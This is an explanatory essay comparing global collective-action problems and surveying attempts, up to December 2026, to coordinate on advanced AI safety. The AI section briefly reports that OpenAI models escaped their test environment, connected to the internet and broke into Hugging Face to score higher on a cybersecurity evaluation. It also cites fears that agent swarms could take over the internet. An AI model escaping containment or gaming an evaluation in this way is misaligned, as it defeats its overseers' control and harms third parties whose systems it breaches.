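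Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether players would give more if they were asked to explain themselves in a review like the one in the Paris Agreement. Reviews were more likely to change what players proposed and pledged than what they gave, and any increase in giving was fairly small. Other kinds of communication may help more. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reported that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages did not sway committed free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep paying when the group had fallen behind.

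### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The players in these games risked tens of euros, while climate change threatens homes and lives. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but the cost of acting also rises, and the theory depends mainly on the ratio of that cost to the stakes. Two studies in the review by Martin and colleagues tested more directly whether the games predict real behaviour, by comparing how people played with how much they gave for carbon credits in a separate task. They found that cooperation in a game may be a poor guide to paying for a real public good.

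Most of the participants have been students, and 92 of the 165 studies in the review used only students. This probably doesn't invalidate the findings, because the online follow-up recruited adults with an average age of about 40 and still found that uncertainty reduced success at the higher threshold. Its weaker result at the lower threshold could be due to the different participants, though the narrower range explains it at least as well.

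Countries also differ far more in wealth and exposure to danger than the players in the main experiments, who all started with the same amount. Poorer players bore a disproportionate share of the cost in two experiments with unequal starting amounts, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens and colleagues, 2018) and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse and colleagues, 2023). Rich countries would probably find it harder to leave poorer ones with such a share in a negotiation, because poorer countries can refuse to sign, but a dispute over who pays could also prevent an agreement.

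The single sudden threshold is a bigger simplification. Climate damage is already happening and grows with each fraction of a degree, and there may be several tipping points at different temperatures. One estimate that Barrett and Dannenberg used put the danger point for the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of CO2, a range the world has already entered. Scientists may never be able to give negotiators one number beyond which disaster is certain. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommended penalizing free riding by other means, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

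The players in the main experiments also decided only for themselves. Each paid from a personal account and kept whatever was left, whereas a government has to divide the cost among people who can vote it out of office, and its successor may drop the policy. Companies that would lose business, such as coal mining firms, can lobby against the policy, but no player in Magdeburg had a reason to want the group to fail.

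## Why knowing the stakes was not enough

Every player in the laboratory games wanted the group to reach its target, but some groups failed because players hoped others would pay. In real politics, some people also want the effort to fail, because they would lose their jobs or property if it succeeded. Researchers disagree about which of these obstacles has done more to hold back climate policy. Some mainly blame a third, the delay between paying for a remedy and benefiting from it years later. All three explanations fit climate change to some degree, so the other cases help show how much each can explain.

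### Free riding among countries

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the classic account of free riding, the economist Mancur Olson expected large groups to do worse than small ones because each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. Each country in the ten-country example gets back a tenth of the good its payment does, but with 200 equal countries, each would get back half a percent. A small group may include one member with enough at stake to act alone, as the United States had over ozone. Other groups need compulsion, or rewards that only contributors receive.

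Governments can tax people to pay for public goods or order factories to pollute less, but no world government can compel countries in this way, as Barrett pointed out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that joining and complying must be in each country's own interest. In Barrett's view, the Kyoto Protocol failed on both counts. It gave key countries no incentive to join, negotiators had to weaken it to attract members, and those members had virtually no incentive to comply. Barrett called smallpox eradication and the protection of the ozone layer "relatively easy" by comparison.

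If free riding is the main problem, the remedy is to penalize it. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's proposal that countries in a climate agreement give one another trade benefits that outsiders could not get. But trade benefits would do much less to help a government that wants to cut emissions but cannot pass a law because its own coal industry opposes it.

### Is climate politics mainly a fight within countries?

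Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argued that such domestic fights are the main obstacle, and that climate politics is mostly distributive conflict. They drew two predictions from the free-riding model and compared them with what governments had done:

- Governments reciprocate, cutting emissions when others do and holding back when others hold back.
- Governments do not act unless a formal agreement limits free riding.

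Their evidence, from policy data, archives and interviews, supported neither prediction. Governments had adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and with or without a treaty that dealt with free riding. Finland, for instance, began taxing carbon in 1990, and Sweden and Norway did so in 1991, before the Rio convention existed. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

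Aklin and Mildenberger also argued that weak policies do not prove free riding, because domestic conflict would produce them too. The two causes are often hard to tell apart. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign a climate treaty that left developing countries without targets or seriously harmed the American economy. The vote looks like a refusal to let others free ride, but the resolution's lead sponsor, Robert Byrd, represented West Virginia, a coal state, and had reason to oppose even a treaty that bound everyone.

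Policy reversals are easier to explain by domestic political conflict. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. The party in power changed in both countries during those years, while each country's share of the benefits of a stable climate stayed much the same.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard free-riding models make neither of the two predictions, so evidence against the predictions doesn't count against the models. Suppose, for example, that each of the ten countries can cut emissions one step at a time, and every step brings each country $1 billion in benefits. A country's first step costs it $0.3 billion, and each further step costs $0.3 billion more than the last. A country that considers only its own interests takes three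 steps, because the fourth would cost $1.2 billion and return only $1 billion. The ten countries would do best if each took 33 steps, since the 33rd costs $9.9 billion and brings them $10 billion in total.

Every country in this example free rides, yet each would take the first three steps without a treaty. The countries are not reciprocating, because three steps are best for each of them whatever the others do. Reciprocity can develop when countries deal with one another repeatedly and punish those that hold back. It is a possible way out of the dilemma, but countries can be in the dilemma without having found it.

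Aklin and Mildenberger replied with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), whose title sums up their position. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic. But if, as they argue, free riding is compatible with some action by every country, with or without a treaty, researchers need another way to test whether it explains weak climate policy.

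*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to test whether governments free-ride on climate policy. In the standard model, a government that considers only its own people sets a carbon price in proportion to its population, because a larger population suffers more of the damage. Suppose a tonne of CO2 does $100 of damage, spread evenly over the world's 8.2 billion people. About $4 of that falls on Americans and 13 cents on Swedes, so the two governments would charge those prices under this model. Sweden actually taxes carbon at more than $100 a tonne in much of its economy, and the United States has no national carbon price.

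Schmidt and colleagues compared countries' average carbon prices in 2020 and found no sign that more populous countries set higher prices, after allowing for differences in income, expected climate damage and other factors. They also cited a survey in which experts from the UN climate convention and the IPCC ranked opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle to climate policy. The experts named free riding as very important less often than most other obstacles.

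The test has gaps. A carbon price doesn't capture subsidies or regulations, which the United States has used more. Members of the European Union also share a carbon market, so for part of their emissions they behave like one large country. Countries' pledges before the Paris conference fit the theory better, since those with less at stake tended to offer less, though a country can make a pledge without acting on it. Still, a small country like Sweden would do almost nothing if it were purely selfish, and it has done a good deal for 35 years.

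*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) found that countries tended to do more about climate change when others did more, whereas many free-riding models assume they do less. The pattern appeared in climate laws passed since 1990 and in two measures of how strict countries' policies are. When other countries' average strictness rose by one point, a country's own score was typically about 0.85 points higher the following year, after allowing for each country's own trend.

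Melnick also examined two US elections. If countries treat American effort as a substitute for their own, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump won in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden won in 2020. There was no clear change after Trump's victory, but after Biden's, the chance that a country would pass a climate law in a given month rose by about seven percentage points, compared with an average of 12 percent. However, the 2020 calculation used laws passed up to four years before and after the election, a period that included the pandemic and a wave of net-zero pledges.

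Melnick presented the results as correlations, not proof of cause. Cheaper solar panels, for example, could have led many governments to act at once without responding to each other. Melnick suggests that governments learn from one another. A country that adopts a strict policy leaves less for others to do, but it also signals that its government expects good returns from clean energy. Melnick's model includes both effects, and learning outweighs free riding when governments are optimistic enough about the returns. Even then, they may all do too little, because none counts the benefits to people in other countries.

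Voters don't seem to insist on reciprocity from other countries either. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions. A foreign government's promise to act increased support for ambitious policy only if the promise was unconditional. In most of the countries, people favoured making part of their own country's pledge conditional only if the unconditional part was already ambitious. However, people did seem more willing to pay when they expected their fellow citizens to pay too.

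These studies make it unlikely that governments set climate policy by narrow national interest alone, but they can't show how much more governments would do if free riding were impossible. Antibiotic resistance is more revealing because free riding and distributive conflict affect different parts of the problem. Nobody campaigns against rewards for new antibiotics the way coal companies campaign against carbon taxes, and the drug industry would welcome the money. Yet governments still pay too little, as one would expect if each hopes that others will fund the drugs. When a country limits antibiotics for farm animals, much of the benefit stays at home, so it has less reason to wait for others, but meat producers have resisted such limits. Both obstacles are real, and which one dominates depends on who would have to pay.

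### Owners with everything to lose

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, explained why fights over climate policy are so bitter. Some owners hold "climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields and coal plants, which add to warming. Others hold "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as beach houses and fisheries, which warming damages. Strict climate policy could make the first kind worthless, and unchecked warming could do the same to the second. Colgan, Green and Hale called this conflict "existential politics" because the losing side may lose its whole way of life.

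Workers' skills can count as assets too. In Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000, a mine and power plant employed 8,000 people and produced a fifth of the country's electricity. A miner there could retrain, but probably for lower pay, and nobody could use the mine for anything except coal. Economists call an asset "specific" when it has little value in any other use. Its owners can't easily move into another industry, so they fight climate policies that threaten it.

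This helps to explain why DuPont gave up CFCs and coal companies haven't given up coal. The ozone treaty also threatened powerful businesses. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance*, put the value of the threatened American industries at more than $350 billion in today's money. But DuPont could use the same chemists and customers for the replacements, while an oil company's most valuable asset is the oil in the ground, which is no use for selling a replacement.

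Colgan and colleagues also distinguished obstruction from free riding. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, while an obstructive government wants to prevent those cuts. Saudi Arabia worked to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5°C limit. A free rider would have no reason to do this, but an oil exporter does, because emissions cuts in any country reduce demand for oil. The American tariff threats over shipping emissions look like obstruction for the same reason.

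Olson's theory also explains why obstruction succeeds so often within a country. Suppose a climate law would cost one coal company $100 million and save ten million people $50 each. Its benefits would be five times its cost. But the company would spend almost $100 million to stop it, while few people would spend a week campaigning for $50. Colgan and colleagues estimated that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. The people who would benefit face a collective action problem of their own, so the rival theories have more in common than the dispute suggests.

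Better knowledge of the stakes can also help opponents of climate action, because owners of fossil fuels learn what they stand to lose. According to Colgan and colleagues, these owners made little effort to fight environmentalists until the mid-1990s. They relied on their importance to the economy and cast doubt on the science, which kept owners of vulnerable property from noticing the threat. Yet Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found that most of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate.

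Colgan and colleagues expected the balance to shift as warming threatened more property and clean industries grew. They pointed to a 2017 letter in which investors holding $22 trillion in assets asked governments to support the Paris Agreement, and to California crab fishermen who sued 30 fossil fuel companies in 2018. Owners may also switch sides, as some carmakers did when they began to invest in electric cars. If enough do, climate policy becomes self-reinforcing, because each law weakens the owners who would repeal it.

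So far, the owners of vulnerable assets have mobilized disappointingly little. More than half the members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance left in 2023, after Republican officials in the United States suggested that the alliance might break competition law. That year the insurer State Farm stopped selling new home policies in California, partly because of the growing risk of disasters. An insurer that withdraws from a dangerous area avoids losses there, whereas lobbying for lower emissions would help its competitors too. Free riding probably weakens the owners of vulnerable assets more than it weakens the owners of coal and oil.

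If the main obstacle is those who would lose from climate action, governments can try to compensate them. Britain compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, which Colgan and colleagues used as an analogy. In 2020 Germany promised two lignite companies €4.35 billion as part of a plan to stop burning coal by 2038. Such payments are often unpopular, and they can encourage other owners to hold out for more. Compensating Saudi Arabia for its oil would also be far too expensive.

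### Costs now and benefits later

The economic loss from closing a coal mine comes at once, while the benefit to the climate is spread over centuries. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, made this delay part of their explanation. They called a problem "super wicked" if it has four features:

- Time is running out. Campaigners for universal health care in the United States failed in 1993 and could try again under Barack Obama, but the CO2 emitted during a delay stays in the air.
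- The people who want to solve the problem also help to cause it, for example by driving and heating their homes.
- No central authority can impose a solution.
- People discount the future irrationally, so their policies favour the present even when they know that delay will cost more.

Levin and colleagues compared the last feature to smoking. Smokers may sincerely plan to quit next month, then put it off when the month arrives. Suppose a government gives costs and benefits in any later year only 60 percent of the weight it gives to those in the current year. A climate law would cost 8 billion dollars when it took effect and bring 10 billion in benefits a year later. If the government considers passing the law next year, both amounts lie in the future, so it weighs a cost of 4.8 billion against benefits of 6 billion and decides to go ahead. When next year comes, the cost counts in full,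 so it weighs 8 billion against 6 billion and postpones the law again. It can do this every year while still intending to act.

Smokers who know they may give in sometimes pay a friend to hide their cigarettes. Levin and colleagues wanted governments to limit their own future choices in a similar way, with policies that are hard to reverse and gain supporters over time. They thought sweeping laws that demand immediate change from everyone usually fail or provoke a backlash, so they preferred small measures that can grow. Germany's guaranteed price for solar power is an example, because every household that installed panels had a reason to defend it.

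Three of the four features don't distinguish the failures from the successes very well. The efforts to protect the ozone layer and eradicate smallpox had no central authority either. The companies that made CFCs also helped to replace them. A fixed deadline probably made it easier to deal with the year 2000 bug. The fourth feature, discounting the future, does more to explain climate change, but "irrational" may be the wrong word for much of this discounting. A 70-year-old who votes against a fuel tax may be selfish about the climate of 2080, but is not mistaken about their own interests.

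Thomas Hale, a political scientist who helped develop the theory about assets, avoids this difficulty in *Long Problems* (2024). A long problem is one whose causes and effects span more than one human generation. In *Governing long problems*, an interview with Maertens (2024), Hale described three obstacles to solving them. First, people who will suffer in the future can't vote or protest today, so their concerns are only "shadow interests". Second, institutions fall behind as a problem changes. The UN climate convention still uses its 1992 list of industrialized countries, although China's emissions have since overtaken those of every country on it. Third, people have to act before the effects are obvious, when the danger is still uncertain and few voters care about it. Hale calls this the "early action paradox".

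The paradox gives opponents an advantage because the costs of acting are known while the benefits are uncertain, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Long Problems* explains. Opponents also need to win only once to block a policy, whereas its supporters have to defend it for decades, according to a passage from the book quoted in *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded* (Milan, 2024). A climate law with a 90 percent chance of surviving each election has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten.

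Hale thinks governments can reduce these obstacles. They already leave some long-term decisions to central banks and courts, which are partly protected from short-term pressure. Many also have an independent office that checks the future cost of their budgets. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, but the commissioner mainly advises, while a central bank can raise interest rates against a minister's wishes. Voters may be unwilling to give an independent body similar power over fuel prices or farming.

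Delayed benefits can't be the whole explanation for inaction, since some of the ozone treaty's benefits were also far in the future. When the American government estimated how many skin cancer deaths the treaty would prevent, it included deaths in the twenty-second century, and it still acted. Delay also explains little about the failures on drug resistance and nuclear weapons, since resistant infections already kill more than a million people a year and a nuclear war could begin at any time. Long delays seem to do the most harm when the cost of acting is high and organized groups resist it.

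### Barrett's classes of public good

How hard a public good is to provide also depends on how countries' efforts combine. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* distinguishes goods that depend on everyone's total effort, on the weakest contributor, or on the single best effort. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the effort that counts is 16 in the first case, 2 in the second and 9 in the third.

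| Class of public good | What counts | Amount provided | Amount if the middle country adds 1 unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The total | 16 | 17 | Cutting emissions |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | 2 | 2 | Eradicating smallpox |
| Single best effort | The largest contribution | 9 | 9 | Deflecting an asteroid |

Countries are usually most tempted to free ride when a good depends on aggregate effort, because each can keep its money and still enjoy nearly all of what the others provide. With a weakest-link good, which depends on the country that does least, a country that holds back spoils the result for itself too. A single best effort needs only one willing country or a small group, but each country that could afford the effort may wait for another to make it.

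Barrett put agreements about what states must not do, such as testing nuclear weapons, in a separate class called mutual restraint. He also discussed standards that countries only have to agree on. The Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which introduces these ideas, gives the example of coordinating international time.

The classes fit some cases well. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, and rich countries helped the weakest links because they too gained from eradication. But the Montreal Protocol succeeded even though ozone depletion, like climate change, was an aggregate-effort problem. Most of the difference in outcome must therefore come from how much the effort cost and whom it hurt.

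Several problems belong to more than one class. Inventing an antibiotic is a single best effort, but using it sparingly takes an aggregate effort. Nuclear disarmament starts as mutual restraint and ends as a weakest-link problem, since one country that kept a few bombs could threaten the rest. Even on climate change, some of the best progress has come from something close to a single best effort, in which a few governments paid to make solar power cheap and everyone else could then use it.

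### The six cases compared

The table compares the six cases by features that might explain why people solved some of the problems and not others. The entries are rough judgements, and several apply only to part of a problem.

| | Climate change | Antibiotic resistance | Nuclear disarmament | Ozone | Smallpox | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the stakes | High among most governments | High | Low on abolition, high on accidental war | High on the harm, less so on the cause of the hole | High | High by the late 1990s |
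| Private benefit from acting | Low at first, now high for solar and wind | High for hygiene, low for new drugs | Low unless rivals disarm too | High for the United States, lower for poor countries | High for most countries | High |
| Decisive actors | A few large emitters, then many others | Few for new drugs, millions for use | Nine states, mainly three | A handful of companies and their governments | Every country with the disease | Millions, each for itself |
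| Organized losers | Many and powerful | Meat producers | Arms contractors | Few once producers switched | Almost none | None |
| Available substitutes | Good for electricity, weaker for steel and flying | Few new drugs | None that all the owners accept | Ready within a few years | None needed | Repaired software |
| Visible threshold | No | No | No | No, but a visible hole | Zero cases | A fixed date |
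| Ease of verification | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Hard in many countries | Hard without inspectors | Easy | Easy | Fairly easy, by testing |
| Means of enforcement | Mainly peer pressure | Almost none | Mainly the threat to rearm | Trade ban | Almost none | Customers, courts and regulators |

Agreement on the stakes does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Nearly all governments accepted the dangers of climate change and antibiotic resistance and still missed their goals. Agreement may still be necessary, since a government that thinks nuclear weapons keep the peace has no reason to abolish them. But knowing what the world would lose is not enough to work out what each government, company or voter would gain by preventing that loss.

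The successes differ from the failures mainly in how much the leading actors stood to gain and how much organized groups stood to lose. In all three successes, the leading actors expected to gain, few people had much to lose, and those who did, like the makers of CFCs, could switch to something else. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* gives a similar explanation for the ozone treaty, adding that skin cancer was a concrete danger people could easily understand. None of the three failures meets these conditions for the problem as a whole, though parts of each one do.

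Substitutes matter largely because they change the other two features. When a cheap replacement appears, acting costs less and fewer businesses need the old product. Governments can help create substitutes, as they did for CFCs and coal power, but it is hard to imagine one for the security they think they get from nuclear weapons.

A small number of actors is neither sufficient nor necessary for collective action. On Olson's theory, nuclear disarmament should be one of the easier problems, because in a small group each member can watch the others and see that its own choice matters. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and two of them own more than four fifths of the usable warheads. They know each other well and have negotiated for decades, but the talks have stopped. When the members of a small group are rivals, its size can make cooperation harder, because each member also sees whom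 it has to fear. Smallpox eradication succeeded even though it needed the cooperation of dozens of countries, including some at war.

A visible threshold seems helpful but not essential. Everybody knew when the Y2K deadline was, and smallpox campaigners knew they had to reach zero cases. Ozone depletion had no such threshold. Based on laboratory results, Hurlstone and colleagues suggested that people might need to know a tipping point to within 10 to 30 percent before they would act to avoid it. The Montreal Protocol worked without that knowledge because countries had other reasons to comply.

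Verification is also not enough by itself. Scientists can estimate a country's fossil fuel emissions fairly well, but this has not made governments keep their promises. Verification matters far more in arms control, though inspections worked only while both governments were willing to let inspectors in.

Enforcement was important for protecting the ozone layer but hardly existed for eradicating smallpox, where most countries already wanted to take part. Agreements need more enforcement when countries are more tempted to hold back. For some problems, though, the most obvious penalties are unacceptable. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues recommended trade pressure to get countries to join an agreement on antimicrobial resistance, but acknowledged ethical concerns. A ban on selling antibiotics to a country outside the agreement could kill patients there.

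Six cases can't prove any of this. Even if each of the eight features were either present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations, and the cases cover only six. The features also tend to occur together. For instance, problems with cheap substitutes usually have fewer organized losers, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains the outcome.

Comparisons within a single problem are more convincing, because people's knowledge of the stakes stays much the same. British officials knew as much about the dangers of antibiotic resistance when they told hospitals to halve MRSA infections as when they considered how to pay for new drugs. The hospitals met the target, and most of the benefit stayed in England. But much of the benefit of a new drug goes to other countries, and Britain pays only a fraction of the cost. Swiss voters rejected a climate law that raised charges on fuel, then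 approved one that offered subsidies two years later, though they had not learned much more about climate change.

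## Attempts to coordinate on AI up to December 2026

Governments began negotiating over the dangers of advanced AI in 2023. They have acknowledged that it could cause catastrophic harm, but they have not agreed on a goal comparable to the 1.5°C limit, so there is little to measure their action against. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. By December a few laws required developers to assess the risks of their models or report accidents, but no government had limited how fast AI could advance.

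### How far people agree about the danger

Experts agree less about AI than about climate change. The second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats AI-assisted cyberattacks as an existing problem but reports wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 1979 Charney's group could give politicians an estimate of future warming with a margin of error. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate the risk, and their guesses range from almost zero to very high.

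Many of the people who build AI systems are worried. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories were not a representative sample, and some may want the tools without wanting to slow down yet. But many of them would lose money in a slowdown, so self-interest does not easily explain their concern.

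The public seems uneasy too. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mentioned a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, in which US voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. These polls have the same weakness as those on climate change, because respondents did not have to give anything up.

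### Summits, company promises and the UN

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories recognized that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to cooperate on research and meet again. The declaration contains no more specific commitments.

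At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, and later twenty, went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit. Each company would define a level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the nearest thing to a declared goal, but each company sets its own limit, much as each country sets its own pledge under the Paris Agreement, and companies face no penalty for breaking the promise. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its framework a promise to stop training a model if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. It argued partly that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued.

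Safety then became a smaller part of the summits. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, and US Vice President J. D. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and more than 80 other countries and organisations, but it was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described a general shift at such meetings from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

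In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarizes evidence but may not prescribe policies, and neither body covers military uses of AI. The assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against. The panel resembles the IPCC, which governments founded four years before they signed the climate convention. Governments have not begun to negotiate a similar convention on the dangers of advanced AI.

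### The call to slow down

The heads of the leading AI companies became more open to slowing down after an accident. AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported that OpenAI's models escaped their confined environment during a test, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

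On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for the whole industry to pace frontier development. Amodei argued that work on preventing the risks could not keep up with the growth in capabilities, and worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement the same day.

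Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, but it could also be a coordination game. Those who signed the July statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which fits both. In a coordination game, the companies would mainly need assurance that the others were slowing down too, while in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties for cheating. Amodei offered to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman promised to match this in some form. Such access provides assurance about safety practices, but to verify a slowdown, inspectors would also have to know how much computing power each company was using and what for.

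### The antitrust suit

Competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to slow down together, an obstacle that governments negotiating about the climate did not face. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers across the country, argue that the companies agreed to hold back their products, partly through the public statements of 12 September, and so reduced the value of a subscription.

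The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. US law gives this argument some support. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors may not defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. But the plaintiffs must first prove that the AI companies made an agreement, and several executives publicly endorsing the same essay may not count as one.

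Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. Both could be right, since sharing research on how to contain a model carries much less legal risk than agreeing when to release one. A promise by federal officials not to prosecute would not fully protect an agreement on release dates, because private customers can also sue. Congress could give fuller protection, but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws.

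### What the White House accepted

Donald Trump at first rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". But on 29 September he and six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page document with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves", which is close to the opposite of slowing down. Amodei signed but called the accord only a start.

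The accord contained no dates. Trump then set up a task force under the director of national intelligence, which told the companies in October to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the task force announced deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. All of this remains voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies could meet every deadline without making a model any safer.

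### Why some people oppose slowing down together

The most serious objection to slowing down is that China might not do the same. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that refusing to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and the Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead. The objection is strong against a long American pause with no way to check on China, but weaker against a modest slowdown that uses up only part of an American lead. It hardly applies to better containment of models during tests, since an American company gains nothing when its own model escapes.

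Delaying AI could also do harm. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of even one year could mean millions of deaths that AI would have prevented. People who think this is likely and the chance of catastrophe is tiny have good reason to oppose a slowdown. Trump said that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

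Other critics distrust the people asking for a slowdown. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that Amodei's fears are a convenient way to crush the competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race is dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect whoever is ahead. That is a good reason for governments to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer even though DuPont expected to profit from limits on them.

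### Binding law in Europe and bills in Congress

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules. Under its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover since August 2026. A second set of rules covers "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of it until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Companies had complained that the technical standards were not ready.

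California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Members of Congress have since put forward three stronger proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compared. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

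| Proposal | Who would test the models | What a company would need before release | Limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal standard to meet | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Compliance with government safety standards | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

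Hashim and colleagues judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under it, the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much the company puts into developing them, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Because the government would set the limits, competitors would not need an agreement that breaks antitrust law. Each company would also know that its American rivals faced the same restrictions.

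The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though just one is a Republican. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If it became law in January 2027, most of the rules would apply from July 2028, ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei feared a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Even January is unrealistic, because all unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and Trump could veto a new bill.

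### Which dangers the measures address

Most of these measures deal with misuse, accidents or loss of control over a model. Few concern gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence.

| Danger | Main measures adopted | Main measures proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, accidents and loss of control over a model | EU rules for capable models, California's law, Seoul commitments, White House accord | All three bills |
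| Development too fast for safety work to keep up | None | SAFE AI Act |
| Loss of income and economic influence | General tax and welfare systems | Disclosure of layoffs, wage insurance, capital accounts |
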